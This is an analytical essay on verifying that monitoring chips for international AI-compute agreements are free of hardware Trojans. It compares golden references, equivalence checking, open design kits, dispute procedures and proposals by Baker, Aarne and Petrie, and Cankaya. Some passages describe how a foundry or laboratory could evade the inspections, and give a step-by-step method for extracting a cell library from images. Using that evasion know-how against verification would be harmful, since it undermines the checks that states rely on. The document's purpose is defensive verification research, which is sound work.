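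The redrawn flip-flop can get past both checks. If the foundry redraws the samples too, they pass every logic test at normal voltage and their image becomes the standard for the rest, because the method assumes that a cell with the right outputs is the right cell. The same foundry also makes the test circuits, so it could try to rig them. Shi and colleagues discuss attacks on the known cells and on the wiring, and propose a secured version of the built-in test to defend against them. The method can't be used on AI processors already in service, because the designer has to include the samples from the start. The inspector still needs a list of which cell belongs where.

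### A layout rebuilt from source code

Two parties who have the source code of a design could each generate the layout themselves, so neither has to accept a file from the other. The code, written in a hardware description language (HDL), specifies what the circuit does. Synthesis software turns it into a list of cells and connections, placement software gives each cell a position, and routing software draws the wires. If both parties get the same layout, neither has inserted anything while going from the code to the file.

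Getting the same layout twice is difficult. Arranging hundreds of thousands of cells optimally is too large a problem to solve exactly, so the software searches for a good arrangement. A new software version, a different random starting point or one changed setting may produce another layout that is just as valid. Engineers also fix late problems by hand. To reproduce a layout, the parties would have to record the exact version of every tool and library, every setting and every manual edit, and both would need access to the same tools, which are often commercial. A backdoor in a shared tool could still put the same Trojan in both layouts.

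Baker and colleagues list a related problem among the open challenges in AI verification, which is to check whether a scanned layout matches its HDL code. The parties may not need identical layouts for this. Behnam describes equivalence checking, in which software gives two circuits f and g the same input x and compares each pair of outputs with an XOR gate. An OR gate combines the results, giving 1 if any pair differs:

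D(x) = [f₁(x) XOR g₁(x)] OR … OR [fₙ(x) XOR gₙ(x)]

A solver then looks for an input that makes D(x) equal 1. If it proves that none exists, the two circuits give the same outputs for every input, including those that testers seldom try.

This check seems more practical for the layout file than for the photographs. Software can read the cells and connections directly from a complete file, whereas even the best programs for tracing wires in images make too many mistakes for a proof. The parties would prove that the file matches the code, and then use imaging to show that the chip matches the file. They would no longer need to reproduce the layout exactly.

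Behnam cautions that formal methods are complex and hard to apply to large designs. The proof also covers only logic and relies on the library's description of each cell, so it would not reveal that a flip-flop resets when the voltage dips. Finding the moved via still requires a drawing of the inside of the cell, which comes from the library however the parties obtain the layout.

### Results for the swapped flip-flop

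The table shows how each reference handles the flip-flop and two smaller versions of the same change. Its entries apply when the images are good enough to show the moved via, the inspector examines an affected chip, and the foundry made the change after the designer finished the layout.

| Reference | Every copy of the cell, on every chip | One copy, on every chip | One copy, on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
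| Layout file with cell interiors | Found | Found | Found |
| Unconfirmed golden chip from the same masks | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Like cells within one chip | Missed | Found | Found |
| Several chips compared with one another | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Known cells built into the design | Missed if the foundry also altered the known cells | Found | Found |
| Layout rebuilt from source code, with cell interiors | Found if the rebuilt layout is the same as the original | Found on the same condition | Found on the same condition |

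If the foundry had put the altered flip-flop in its library before the designer started work, none of the six comparisons would reveal it, because the designer's file, the rebuilt file and the chip would all match. An engineer with access to the library's drawing of the cell could still find the flaw by studying that drawing.

### Secrecy of layouts and cell libraries

Only the two references that include cell interiors reliably expose the flip-flop, and foundries guard those interiors. Zhu, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Algorithm-Assisted Golden-Free Standard Cell Library Extraction from SEM Images*, note that cell libraries are often proprietary or tightly controlled, and that someone examining an off-the-shelf chip may not know its process generation. Puschner and colleagues published anonymised layout files that omit the interiors, so other researchers can use them to look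 for a cell that differs from others of the same type, but not for a cell type that is wrong in every instance.

This secrecy protects less than it appears to, because anyone who photographs the chip sees the cells anyway. Dorschel and colleagues worked out the via patterns of four libraries from the published images and the anonymised labels. Zhu and colleagues showed how to recover a library without any labels:

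1. Cut an image of the contact layer into rows of cells.
2. Give each distinct column of contacts a short code, so that a row becomes a string of text.
3. Search for pieces of text that recur, by repeatedly joining, splitting, lengthening and shortening candidates and keeping those that account for most of the text.
4. Merge fragments that belong together.

The search found every cell type in both the 90 nm and 32 nm layouts of an encryption circuit. These layouts came from a teaching kit, so noisy photographs of a real chip may be harder to search. Because the search discards patterns that occur only once, it is better at recovering a cell library than at finding a single odd cell.

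A complete layout file still reveals far more than photographs of one layer. It contains every layer and all the wiring, in a form that a rival could send to a factory, so the owner has good reason to look for ways to disclose less.

The reference could consist of only the via positions for each cell type. Dorschel and colleagues say their comparison would work with positions from the manufacturer's library, and that libraries typically contain only hundreds of types, so the list would be short. The list would leave out the transistor dimensions and the wiring but still expose the altered flip-flop. It would also reveal little that the inspector could not learn from the photographs, which should make it easier for a foundry to accept.

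The owner could also commit to the full layout without showing it. Before fabrication, the owner would divide the file into small tiles, add a secret random number to each so that nobody could guess its contents, and give the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of every tile. Once the chips arrive, the owner would reveal only the tiles that the inspector picks at random, and the inspector would check each against its fingerprint and against the same spot on the chip. If the altered flip-flop occurs in half the tiles, checking five gives a 97% chance of seeing it. If a Trojan is confined to one tile in 10,000, checking 100 would still leave a 99% chance of missing it. Comparison within the chip is good at finding such isolated changes, so it would complement this check.

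Lee and colleagues propose sharing trained software instead of images. The software marks the vias and wires in a photograph, but the inspector still needs a reference that shows where they belong.

### Openly published kits and designs

The conflict with secrecy largely disappears if the library is public. A process design kit is the package of cell drawings, manufacturing rules and device models that a foundry gives its customers, and a few foundries have let theirs be published. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists open kits from the German research institute IHP (130 nm), SkyWater (130 nm and 90 nm) and GlobalFoundries (180 nm). There is also open design software, such as OpenROAD.

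Bellemare wants to build security chips whose users don't have to trust the manufacturer. One requirement is "proof of fabrication", meaning that others can verify that a chip matches its open design. Bellemare suggests doing this by imaging chips under a microscope, and selecting them at random if the imaging destroys them.

With an open kit and an open design, both parties have the complete layout, including the insides of the cells. They can run the same version of the same free tools and read the tools' code. Either party can also search the library for a suspicious flip-flop before anyone makes a chip. But attackers get the same information. Bellemare responds with a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military cryptography in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy obtains it. Much of the chip industry instead adds unnecessary elements to confuse anyone who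 tries to copy a design, which would also make an honest inspection harder.

Bellemare acknowledges that open hardware is far behind the cutting edge. A 90 nm process is too old for a modern AI processor, but it could be enough for a small monitoring chip, and the older process would make that chip easier to inspect. Publishing the process design kit does not guarantee that the foundry follows it, so the parties would still have to image the chips.

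## When rival states do not accept the same reference

Two states can use an open design kit to compare a chip with the same file, but neither has to accept the result. Even if the match is perfect, a state can still question who ran the microscope or who wrote the file.

### The argument behind an inspection

An inspector who declares a shipment of chips clean relies on four premises:

1. The inspected chip matches the reference.
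2. The reference is harmless, meaning that a chip built exactly to it would do nothing beyond what both sides agreed.
3. The instruments and software reported honestly.
4. The inspected chips stand for those in use.

All four premises have to hold, so a state that is 90% sure of each, independently, should be only about 66% sure that the chips in use are clean. Random draws from a sealed batch support the fourth premise, but a rival can dispute the other three even if nobody has cheated.

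Two states can install a device once each state's own laboratory approves it. They need to agree with each other only if one laboratory finds a problem, because the other state then stands accused. A procedure can work well for approving devices but badly for resolving such accusations.

### Disputes about the design

If the other side wrote the layout file, a suspicious state will want to know why it should trust the contents.

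The best response is a design simple enough for engineers from both sides to study in full. The parties then publish its hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and each laboratory checks the hash before comparing a chip with the design. The parties have to agree on one specific file because GDSII files record when each part was last modified, so two files with identical shapes can have different hashes.

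Some useful circuits may be small enough for two rival teams to examine every gate. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a prototype called TrustGuard, which sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world and repeats the processor's arithmetic before letting any result out. Its design takes 3,543 lines of hardware description language. Ansari describes a proposed block that checks an AI chip's operating licence with fewer than 40,000 transistors. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, too many for the teams to examine this way.

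The hash fixes which design serves as the reference, but it does not show that the design can be trusted. Aarne and Petrie think that states could verify existing firmware and chip logic, but they are less hopeful about enclosures and other physical defences, which are harder to prove correct. They expect that sufficiently suspicious states may accept only a new design that they write together.

Even a published design can depend on closed firmware. In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an engineer who built the open-source laptop Novena with Sean Cross recalls that vetting its parts mostly taught them how little they could trust, and that no modern computer would start without several pieces of closed firmware. The agreed design of a monitoring device therefore has to include all the code that runs before the agreed program.

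An owner who refuses to publish could let a trusted computer examine the secret design and report only a verdict. Baker and colleagues include this option, but note that it is secure only on hardware the Verifier already has other reasons to trust, which makes it a poor way to establish trust in the first device. They also suggest that owners may have less to lose from publishing than they fear, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. An owner might reasonably answer that publishing would still expose the designs to many more people.

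### Disputes about the specimen

A rival state can also doubt that the chip matches the reference. The parties can remove some doubts beforehand by agreeing on the tolerance for a match and barring the lookalike cells that Dorschel and colleagues identified.

The choice of specimen is a more basic problem, because a state that runs the only laboratory could image a clean chip made for the purpose. Each side should therefore draw its own samples from the sealed batch and image them in its own laboratory. Neither side then has to trust the other's images, though a state with a poor laboratory could still miss changes that only a better one would show.

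Two laboratories can honestly disagree because they tested different chips. Suppose someone altered 1% of a large batch and each side takes 60 chips. Each has a 45% chance of drawing at least one altered chip, so about half the time one laboratory will have at least one altered chip and the other will have none. The states should therefore agree in advance that a clean result from one laboratory does not refute a finding by the other.

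### Disputes about instruments and software

A laboratory could retouch an image or set its software's threshold so that suspicious cells pass. To guard against this, the laboratories exchange the raw image tiles and their microscope settings before any software has stitched, cleaned or marked the tiles. Each laboratory publishes a hash of every tile as soon as the microscope produces it, and each side analyses the other's tiles with its own software.

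This works well for honest errors, such as a bad seam or a threshold that suits one microscope and not another. It does little against a laboratory that forges a tile before hashing it. Separate samples protect better against this. If every chip contains a Trojan and one laboratory edits it out of its images, the rival laboratory will still see it in its own specimens.

A state might also distrust its own microscope if a company in the rival state built it. Cankaya would treat any information-processing chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it had it made and assembled domestically. Taken literally, this rule covers the microscope's computer, so the inspector would need a second microscope to inspect it. But rigging a microscope to hide tampering seems far-fetched, because its maker would have to know, perhaps years ahead, which feature of which chip to hide.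 Photographing some samples on a machine from another country would make the attack even harder.

### Why two foundries' chips do not look alike

The states could try to do without a reference. Each would make the monitoring chip in its own foundry from the same source code, and they would then compare photographs. An attacker would have to corrupt both foundries in the same way.

Untampered chips from two foundries differ almost everywhere, because each foundry has its own cell library. The cells have different widths, so they and their wires end up in different places. The metal layers can also differ in number and spacing. Software that compared two such chips position by position would flag nearly every cell, and a Trojan would be hidden among the differences.

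One foundry would have to copy the other's process for the images of their chips to match. This would be a large engineering project, and the two states would have to share manufacturing secrets that they have strong reasons to keep.

The states can compare what the chips do. Once each chip has been matched to its own layout file, equivalence-checking software can show that both files implement the same logic. Alternatively, the states can run the two chips side by side and compare their outputs, without either state needing a photograph of the other's chip. Neither method detects physical effects such as a deliberate radio leak, so the devices would still need shielding.

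This problem will probably become more common. Ansari argues that controls built into hardware are practical only while a few firms and countries dominate chip manufacturing, and that this period is ending. With more foundries, more states would have their own chips, and their rivals would have no matching reference photographs.

### Three hundred flagged cells

Suppose the Verifier supplies monitoring chips made in a 28 nm process, each with 1.5 million standard cells. The Prover's laboratory photographs one chip from the back and flags 300 cells as altered. The Verifier's laboratory receives the raw images and says dust caused the apparent alterations.

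In the public test with four chips, the software flagged 360 untouched cells on a 28 nm chip of about this size. A clean chip would therefore produce roughly 300 flags, so the count alone supports the Verifier. But 297 of the flags could come from dust and noise, and the other three from a Trojan. Both laboratories would then be partly right, so they have to settle the dispute cell by cell.

The states can start with the images they have. Dirt does not follow the boundaries between cells. A hair crosses several cells, and a speck may hide part of one cell and leave the rest of it normal. A replaced cell differs within its own outline, with sharply imaged vias in the wrong places and ordinary cells on either side.

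Next, the Prover's laboratory can clean the specimen and photograph the flagged positions again, with the Verifier's staff in the room. This is possible because back-side preparation leaves the transistors in place. Flags caused by loose dirt should move or disappear.

A second chip from the same masks is a stronger test. If flags fell at random, two chips with 300 each would share

300 × 300 / 1,500,000 = 0.06

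positions on average. The chance of sharing five or more would be less than one in 100 million. A handful of repeated flags would therefore rule out random dust. It would not prove tampering, since hard-to-classify cells and mask flaws also cause repeats.

The analysts have to identify what is at each repeated position. If the image clearly shows a different cell from the same library, a manufacturing defect is a poor explanation. The laboratories can then delayer another chip from the front, trace the wires around the suspicious cells and work out what the change does. A group of cells that opens a path to a stored key only after a rare input is hard to explain as an accident.

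Electrical tests also help. If all 300 flags were real replacements scattered at random, the chip would almost certainly malfunction, so a specimen that passed its tests before the laboratory opened it probably has few or no real replacements.

If the second chip shows nothing, the Verifier's case is much stronger but still incomplete, because a mask change may affect only some chips. The second chip should therefore come from the same wafer and mask position as the first.

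### When the specimen no longer exists

If a laboratory delayers a chip and announces a month later that it found a feature suggesting tampering, the accused state can't check the feature and may suspect that it never existed.

Losing a specimen matters little if the change was made in the masks, because other chips from the same wafer should have the same change. The parties can therefore seal a few neighbouring chips from the wafer when they draw each specimen. The accusing laboratory publishes the coordinates of the suspicious cells and what it claims is there, and the two sides then open a sealed neighbour together. The laboratory has never handled that chip, so it could not have added a Trojan to support a false claim.

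The reserve resembles the second sample that sports authorities keep in a doping case. They can divide urine into two equivalent parts, but cutting a die in half gives each laboratory a different part of the circuit. The second sample therefore has to be a neighbouring chip, which cannot settle a dispute about a change made to one chip alone.

Only the images of such a change remain. Participants in the workshop behind *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* worried about false claims by the inspecting laboratory and about how to prove the identity of a half-destroyed chip. The parties can prevent some of these problems by working in stages. They jointly photograph the package and its markings, and the laboratory stops after each layer until both sides have accepted the images. Either side can then ask to examine a strange feature while it is still there. This slows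 the inspection and requires admitting the rival's staff to the laboratory.

Some disputes will still remain unresolved. Cankaya describes a dilemma for AI verification in general. If a cheater can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, the threat of detection deters less, but if every malfunction counts as cheating, the agreement soon collapses. He proposes learning the system's usual false alarms through testing and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. No procedure can guarantee such a finding if the only altered chip is no longer available.

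Under a more modest rule, the parties would discard the batch without blaming anyone. This costs little if the monitoring chips are cheap, but either side could use repeated alarms to delay the agreement, so the parties would need a limit on unexplained alarms. They would also need a rule for a state that refuses to hand over the sealed chips. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define such a refusal as a violation in itself, and that nuclear inspectors already treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a real breach.

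Unresolved disputes also weaken deterrence. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, that a state which wants to stay undetected will not cheat if the chance of detection times the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. For chip inspections, the rule needs another factor:

p · a · C > G

Here p is the chance that a laboratory finds the change, a is the chance that the accusation survives the dispute, C is the cheater's loss and G is the cheater's gain. If the laboratory finds half of all changes and every accusation succeeds, C has to be more than twice G to deter cheating. If four in five accusations fail because of disputes about dust, C has to be more than ten times G at the same detection rate. A better microscope raises p, while sealed reserves and exchanged images raise a and are probably cheaper.

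### The nuclear template

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Suppose a state agrees to dismantle warheads and presents sealed containers. The inspectors want to confirm that each holds a real warhead, but the state won't let them see the design. In the template method, they measure the radiation from one warhead that both sides accept as genuine, store the result as a template and compare readings from the other containers with it.

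The raw measurement would reveal too much, so a device called an information barrier processes it and shows only whether the item matches. Cankaya describes two American designs, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET analyses the detector data with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and gives a go or no-go answer. TRIS uses custom hardware to compare a compressed radiation spectrum.

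The template is the nuclear equivalent of a golden chip. If the host state presents a dummy as the first warhead, every similar dummy will match it, just as chips made from the same altered masks match each other. In both cases, a match is evidence that an item is genuine only if the reference is already trusted.

Chip inspection differs from warhead inspection in how inspectors can come to trust the specimen. One proposal for warheads is to pick the template at random from missiles in service, on the reasoning that a state is unlikely to defend itself with dummies. This doesn't work for chips, because an altered monitoring chip still does its ordinary job, so finding it in service is no evidence that it is clean. Instead of confirming that something is present, as with a warhead, chip inspectors mostly want to confirm that nothing extra is, and a Trojan may be a few cells among 1.5 million.

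Chip inspectors are better off in other respects. Two states can publish the design of a monitoring chip and exchange full images of the chip, so they need no information barrier. They can also destroy hundreds of specimens.

Nuclear verification also depends on trusted chips, because both sides must trust the electronics in the information barrier. According to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely minimal custom chips. Money and politics may explain part of this record, but it is the closest precedent for what an AI agreement would need, and it is discouraging for larger chips.

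### Building a chip that both sides trust

There are several proposals for building a shared chip despite this difficulty. Baker and colleagues consider a case where the Verifier trusts neither the manufacturer nor the designer. They would delayer a random sample of chips to show that the chips match the claimed layout, then show that the layout matches the claimed circuit with no analogue additions, and separately check the circuit for backdoors.

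An untrusted designer also creates problems beyond the circuit itself. Designers normally hold the keys that approve firmware updates, so the parties would need a way to revoke those keys. A designer could also understate a chip's speed to hide computing power, and inspectors might have to work out its true speed from images of the circuits. Baker and colleagues call these problems possibly resolvable, which seems fair for a small security module but optimistic for a whole AI processor.

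The chip belongs to one of six layers of verification, which also include external sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If the imaging remains in dispute, a state can rely on the other layers.

Aarne and Petrie put more weight on watching production. Staff from each major bloc would be at the factory, and the machines could be locked so that they make only the agreed design. A different organisation from the manufacturer would test the chips, and each production line's output would go to test facilities chosen at random. A small random sample, for example one device in 1,000, would be tested extensively, and laboratories would image some or all of it in detail.

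Assigning chips to test facilities at random is a good defence against a corrupt facility. If each of two blocs runs half the facilities, the chance that ten altered chips all go to the attacker's facilities is about one in 1,000. But these facilities mainly run automated electrical tests, which can fail to trigger a dormant Trojan even when the tester is honest. Random assignment also does not make the attacker's bloc accept an honest facility's results.

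This scheme would image few of the devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if 1,000 devices were compromised, there would be a 63% chance of sampling at least one of them. If laboratories imaged a tenth of the sample, the chance of imaging a compromised device would fall to about 10%, and if only one device were compromised, it would be one in 10,000. Security against small attacks therefore comes almost entirely from the guards and locked machines. Aarne and Petrie would probably agree, since they aim to make production harder to attack than the devices in the field.

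Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral third-party verification authorities and ways for companies to share data without exposing their secrets. They want shared checks that make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed", even between geopolitical competitors. A neutral laboratory could resolve a deadlock over the 300 cells and would help states that lack a good laboratory. The two rivals would still have to agree that it is neutral, and its microscopes could not show whether the reference is harmless.

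Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* argues that a verifiable chip supply chain is within reach and cites research on its separate parts. The paper is about secure processors for decentralised computing rather than arms control, and the users of those processors want protection against a dishonest manufacturer. These users can choose among suppliers and walk away, which two states in a treaty cannot easily do.

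### Doing without a shared chip

Cankaya rejects the goal. He calls mutual trust in silicon between rival nations "borderline impossible" and recommends that researchers give a low priority to general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rivals could both trust. In his design each state relies only on chips from its own supply chain, and the devices check one another:

1. The Verifier's tap sits in the Prover's data centre, on the link that carries traffic in and out of a group of AI servers. It sends the Verifier only hashes of that traffic.
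2. An optical splitter copies the tap's output to the Prover, who recomputes the hashes from a stored copy of the traffic. If the tap sends anything else, the Prover sees it.
3. The light could still carry a hidden signal in its timing or wavelength. The Prover's equipment therefore converts it to an electrical signal and back, and another splitter lets the Verifier's device confirm that the message is unchanged.
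4. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random. The Prover loads the matching data into an isolated room with at least three computers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. They repeat the AI computation separately, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

The computers in the room need powerful AI processors, which nobody can vet completely. So in Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer gives an untrusted AI processor the inputs but not the answer the Prover declared. The small computer then compares the processor's answer with the declared one. A Trojan in the processor can't simply copy the declared answer, because the processor never receives it.

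Both states have to inspect only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures. A common type of splitter is two glass fibres fused together and should contain no electronics, so the reference is close to trivial. An X-ray image that can expose a hidden die in a package should largely confirm that the splitter contains none. If the parties want to cut a part open, Cankaya suggests making it replaceable during operation, so that an inspector can take it to a laboratory at short notice.

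Chip imaging would still be useful, because Cankaya wants random checks on who made each device. The Verifier holds the layout of its own tap, so it can compare the chip images against that layout without asking the Prover to accept the reference.

The scheme replaces this difficulty with others. The computers in the isolated room handle the Prover's most valuable models, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A malicious computer could leak one bit each time it blocked a result by deliberately giving a wrong answer, so the parties have to limit such faults. The room and the data centre need guards and sensors for as long as the agreement lasts. The three computers must also not share a flaw, which is hard to ensure when much of the world buys its components from the same firms. The scheme suits states that can make their own chips. Others would have to rely on a friendly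 bloc or hope that the rival blocs don't collude.

Nobody has built the complete system, and Cankaya presents the paper as a draft for others to correct. One component he considers suitable, a filter hardwired to remove hidden signals from network traffic, does not exist yet.

### What the proposals disagree on

| Proposal | What both sides have to trust | Role of chip imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | A vetted design and a sample of chips that matches it | Delayering of a random sample, possibly only of the security module |
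| Aarne and Petrie | A joint, vetted or duplicated design, and supervised production | Detailed images of some or all of a small random sample |
| Ilhan and colleagues | Neutral verification authorities | At most one layer, since no single technique is enough |
| Cankaya | Splitters, one-way links and enclosures | No deep inspection of shared chips |

The sharpest disagreement is about whether inspectors can show that a chip contains nothing harmful. Cankaya's main technical example is the doping Trojan, which he describes as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Results with passive voltage contrast show that this claim is too strong. But nobody appears to have applied that method to a whole commercial die, so for a large processor, his conclusion that inspectors cannot rule out harmful changes is more defensible than his claim about the doping Trojan.

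The two camps disagree less than they seem to about very small chips. Cankaya grants that nuclear researchers succeeded with extremely minimal chips, and his own taps are supposed to be minimal and impossible to reprogram. Baker and colleagues would focus the imaging on a security module. Aarne and Petrie need a more complex circuit, because their guarantee processor has to apply rules that governments can change later, and that complexity creates more places to hide something.

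They also differ on what to do when trust fails. Aarne and Petrie consider duplicated processors, one from each bloc, that lock the device if their outputs differ. This resembles Cankaya's isolated room, but both processors are inside the device, so both blocs must trust the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures from different blocs. Cankaya's splitters let each state make the comparison on its own equipment, but they require a guarded room in every monitored data centre or a secure way of moving the data to a shared one.

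Cankaya and Ansari also differ on timing. Cankaya wants equipment that states could install on existing AI hardware within weeks or months. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of those chips were in use. A state that expects to need an agreement soon has a strong reason to prefer Cankaya's approach, even if it believes its laboratories could eventually verify a shared chip.
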